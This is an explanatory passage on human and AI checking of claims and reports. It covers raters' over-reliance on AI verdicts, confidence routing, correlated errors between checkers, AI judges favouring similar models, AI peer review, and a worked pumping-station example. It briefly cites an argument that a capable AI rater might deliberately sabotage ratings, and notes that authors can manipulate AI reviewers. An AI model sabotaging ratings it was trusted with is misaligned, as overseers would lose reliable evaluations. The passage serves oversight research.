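Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning. Those who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the highest rate of any group, but this help was also among the most harmful when the AI was wrong. Showing a debate between two AI arguments didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help raters, who may have ignored the text because there was so much of it.

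The verdict alone, and the reasoning without it, also seemed to lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, but those drops could be due to chance. Search results with quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, and accuracy was 64% instead of 62% when the AI was wrong. This was the only version that clearly improved accuracy overall. Quotations give readers evidence to judge for themselves, instead of a verdict they can accept without judging.

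With quotations and several raters per sentence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing the doubtful ones to them gave a system accuracy of 90.3%. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate. An organisation that gives its checkers an assistant should therefore test again whether it helps once they have some experience.

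### Does routing work for other claims?

Two later attempts to repeat this success on a wider range of tasks mostly failed. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, routing by confidence scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three people with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 3,957 items, many of them close to the daily work of overseeing AI systems, such as spotting an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer. The groups were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude on 65.3%. A perfect router, which picked the right answer whenever either had it, would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score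 was 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

The difference seems to be how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. DeepMind's fact-checker was right about 92% of the time when its confidence was above the threshold and 60% when it was below. In Xu's study, the model's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. In Shi's, the AUC of stated confidence (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, which was better than chance but evidently not good enough for routing.

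Shi and colleagues also found that people were less useful as checkers when they had AI assistance. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with an explanation. The result was similar when Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. People also recognised unsafe plans less often with help, at 81.2% and 84.9% with the two methods, compared with 89.7% without it. The researchers did not randomise who received help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this. Still, people who are asked to catch an AI's mistakes may catch fewer of them if they are shown its answer.

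### Choosing checkers who make different mistakes

The value of a second checker depends on how often both miss the same error. Suppose each misses a share p of errors, and score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. Each checker's scores then have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If their misses were unrelated, both would miss p² of the errors. The correlation r between their misses measures the excess over that:

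r = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The second checker therefore catches errors that the first one missed, and these make up (1 − r)·p(1 − p) of all errors. The table shows this share for two checkers that each miss 40% of errors.

| Correlation, r | Both miss | Extra errors the second checker catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24 |
| 0.41 | 26% | 14 |
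| 0.5 | 28% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 10 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 between two checkers' errors halves the benefit of adding the second, and a second checker that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first adds nothing. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini.

A person can be worse than the second model and still add as much. If the checkers miss different shares, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

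P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

With r at 0.41, a person who misses half of the errors leaves 30% of them undetected by either checker, the same as a second model that misses only 40%. But somebody who misses 70%, like the medical referees in the planted-error studies, would add just three catches per 100. If the same person's misses were unrelated to the model's, they would add 12. So it helps to ask people to look for different things from the AI, even if they aren't very good at finding them. (These correlations come from short questions, so they are only a rough guide to how people and models would read a paper.)

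Litvak's test shows how much combining several AI systems can help. The best one found 71 of the 100 errors, and all of them together found 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which also increase when systems are combined. Two checkers who each flag 10% of true claims will flag 19% between them if their false alarms are unrelated.

### Are the models becoming more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They start from an existing measure called error consistency:

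k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For equally accurate models, k is the same as r in the formula above. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability a model gives to each answer.

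The researchers then had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble one another, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy (0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge). A judge that shares a model's mistaken belief is likely to mark the resulting answer as correct. In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions with known answers (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

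Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Their judges date from 2024, so the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, an organisation that replaces two mediocre AI reviewers with two excellent ones will catch more errors, but having a second reviewer will help less than it expects.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale with a maximum of 1.

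| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude) |

The researchers generated the AI reviews in this table for 60 papers. The gap was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received. Reviews that a detection tool labelled as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest.

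Some of the similarity between AI reviews is just phrasing. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers. Reviews with similar wording can still make different criticisms, so the overlap in individual criticisms that Kim and colleagues measured is better evidence that AI reviewers repeat one another. Baumann and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers. That may be no higher than for people, since the 2014 NeurIPS experiment implies a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 for two human reviewers, depending on whether we calculate it from individual scores or committee averages.

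### Replace, complement or stop?

Advocates of replacing human reviewers can argue that an AI review costs less than a cup of coffee, that referees miss errors, and that committees disagree with each other. They can also cite experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the person, and adding the person made the results less accurate.

Baumann and colleagues reply that human mistakes are spread over many people and partly cancel out, while a widely used model repeats its mistakes in every review. An author who works out how to please one human referee gains nothing with the next. This argument works for mistakes that are peculiar to individuals, but people share some failings too, such as not looking up references. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and because people's values change,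 so somebody has to keep asking them what they want.

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones. Their results support this, since each group found important problems that the other missed. But somebody has to find time to check the extra review, and AAAI's respondents complained about long reviews that dwelt on trivia.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to stop using AI systems to write reviews, at least until AI reviewers preserve the diversity of opinion that human reviewers provide and authors cannot easily manipulate them. They found that rewriting a paper can raise the scores that AI reviewers give it. They also report that, among reviews submitted to ICLR, scores in human reviews predicted the conference's decisions better than scores in AI-generated ones, though such decisions are an unreliable guide to a paper's quality.

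Their position is less absolute than the paper's title. They accept AI for tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as finding invented references, and they praise ICLR's trial of AI feedback to referees. AAAI's reviews had no scores, so the worry about manipulated scores doesn't apply directly to them, but the worry about sameness does. A ban also isn't easy to enforce. ICML, another machine learning conference, hid watermarks in its papers to detect reviewers who used a language model after agreeing not to. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

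In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) thinks any AI reviewer can be manipulated, because authors will produce more of whatever it rewards and put less effort into what it can't measure. She therefore asks what AI reviewers should reward. Integrity checks test whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance whether its references exist and its code produces its results. A paper that fails has a problem, but one that passes may still be worthless. Other checks look for signs of good science, such as whether the authors announced their analysis in advance or whether the result holds when they analyse the data differently.

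Hullman objects to ranking or rejecting papers by these signs, because none of them reliably indicates quality. For example, a result may hold in 90 out of 100 alternative analyses because it is true, or because most of them share the same flaw. The analyses are not a random sample, so 90% is not the probability that the result is right. She adds that Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than its rival, so a strict filter might have screened it out.

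Hullman's argument is conceptual, and she doesn't measure how authors respond to AI reviewers. But it improves on the rule of giving people and AI the work each does best, because an editor who knows that AI is good at checking robustness still needs to know what to do with the result. She wants the developers of these tools to state what each signal is supposed to show, under what assumptions, and how it should affect the decision. It seems reasonable to demand the same of any organisation that acts on AI reviews.

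### Checking a 60-page report from an AI system

Suppose a water company asks an AI system whether it could inspect its 400 pumping stations every two years instead of every year. The system analyses ten years of maintenance records and concludes in a 60-page report that the company could, because failures would rise only from 12 to 13 a year.

Before opening the report, the engineer who asked the question spends half an hour writing down what she wants to know, what counts as a failure and what any good answer must include, such as how it treats missing records. Everyone can then use her notes to spot omissions. The notes also record how she understood the question before a fluent report could change her mind.

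The work then goes in this order:

1. Software runs the report's code and compares the output with every table. An AI system confirms that each reference exists and opens it to see whether it supports the claim, because AI reviewers often don't do this unless they have to. (If the report contained a formal proof, a proof checker would handle the individual steps, and a person would still have to read the theorem.)
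2. Two AI reviewers look for faults, without seeing each other's work. They come from different developers, and neither is related to the model that wrote the report. One gets the data and redoes the main analysis. The other gets the text and the engineer's list, and looks for gaps and for conclusions that don't follow. Each may raise five points, with the relevant passage or calculation for each.
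3. While they work, the engineer reads about ten pages, covering the question, the definitions, the excluded data and the recommendation. She writes down her own view before she sees the AI reviews.
4. She then looks at the passages and calculations behind each point, and only afterwards at what the AI reviewers concluded from them.

The last two steps follow from the results on over-reliance, but nobody has tested this exact sequence. Shi and colleagues suggest trying a process where people give their judgement before seeing the AI's advice.

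Most of the 60 pages never reach the engineer. These things do:

- any fault that would change the recommendation if it were real
- any point on which the AI reviewers disagree or have low confidence
- anything on her list that neither reviewer can find in the report
- any invented reference or table that the code doesn't reproduce, even if the system has since corrected it, because it is a reason to distrust the rest
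- a random sample of the claims that passed every check.

The sample is needed because DeepMind's fact-checker was confident in more than half of its errors. If 200 claims pass and 10 are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one wrong claim about two times in three, and a sample of 40 will about nine times in ten. If she finds one, she should stop trusting the passes and have a specialist review the whole analysis.

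Ten criticisms at nine and a half minutes each take about 95 minutes. Twenty sampled claims take another 50 minutes at two and a half minutes each, which is how long people needed to check a claim against Wikipedia passages. Including the list and the reading, the engineer spends about three and a half hours, though technical claims could easily take longer.

Suppose the code runs, the references exist and the AI reviewers raise only small points. On page 11, the engineer reads that the report counts a failure when a station loses pressure. On her list, a failure is any pump that stops. Most stations have a backup pump, so the main one can be dead for months without the pressure dropping. Finding dead pumps is the main reason for the inspections. The figures of 12 and 13 are correct, but they leave out most of the failures she asked about. She sends the report back with her definition, and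 the checks start again from the code because every table depends on how a failure is defined.
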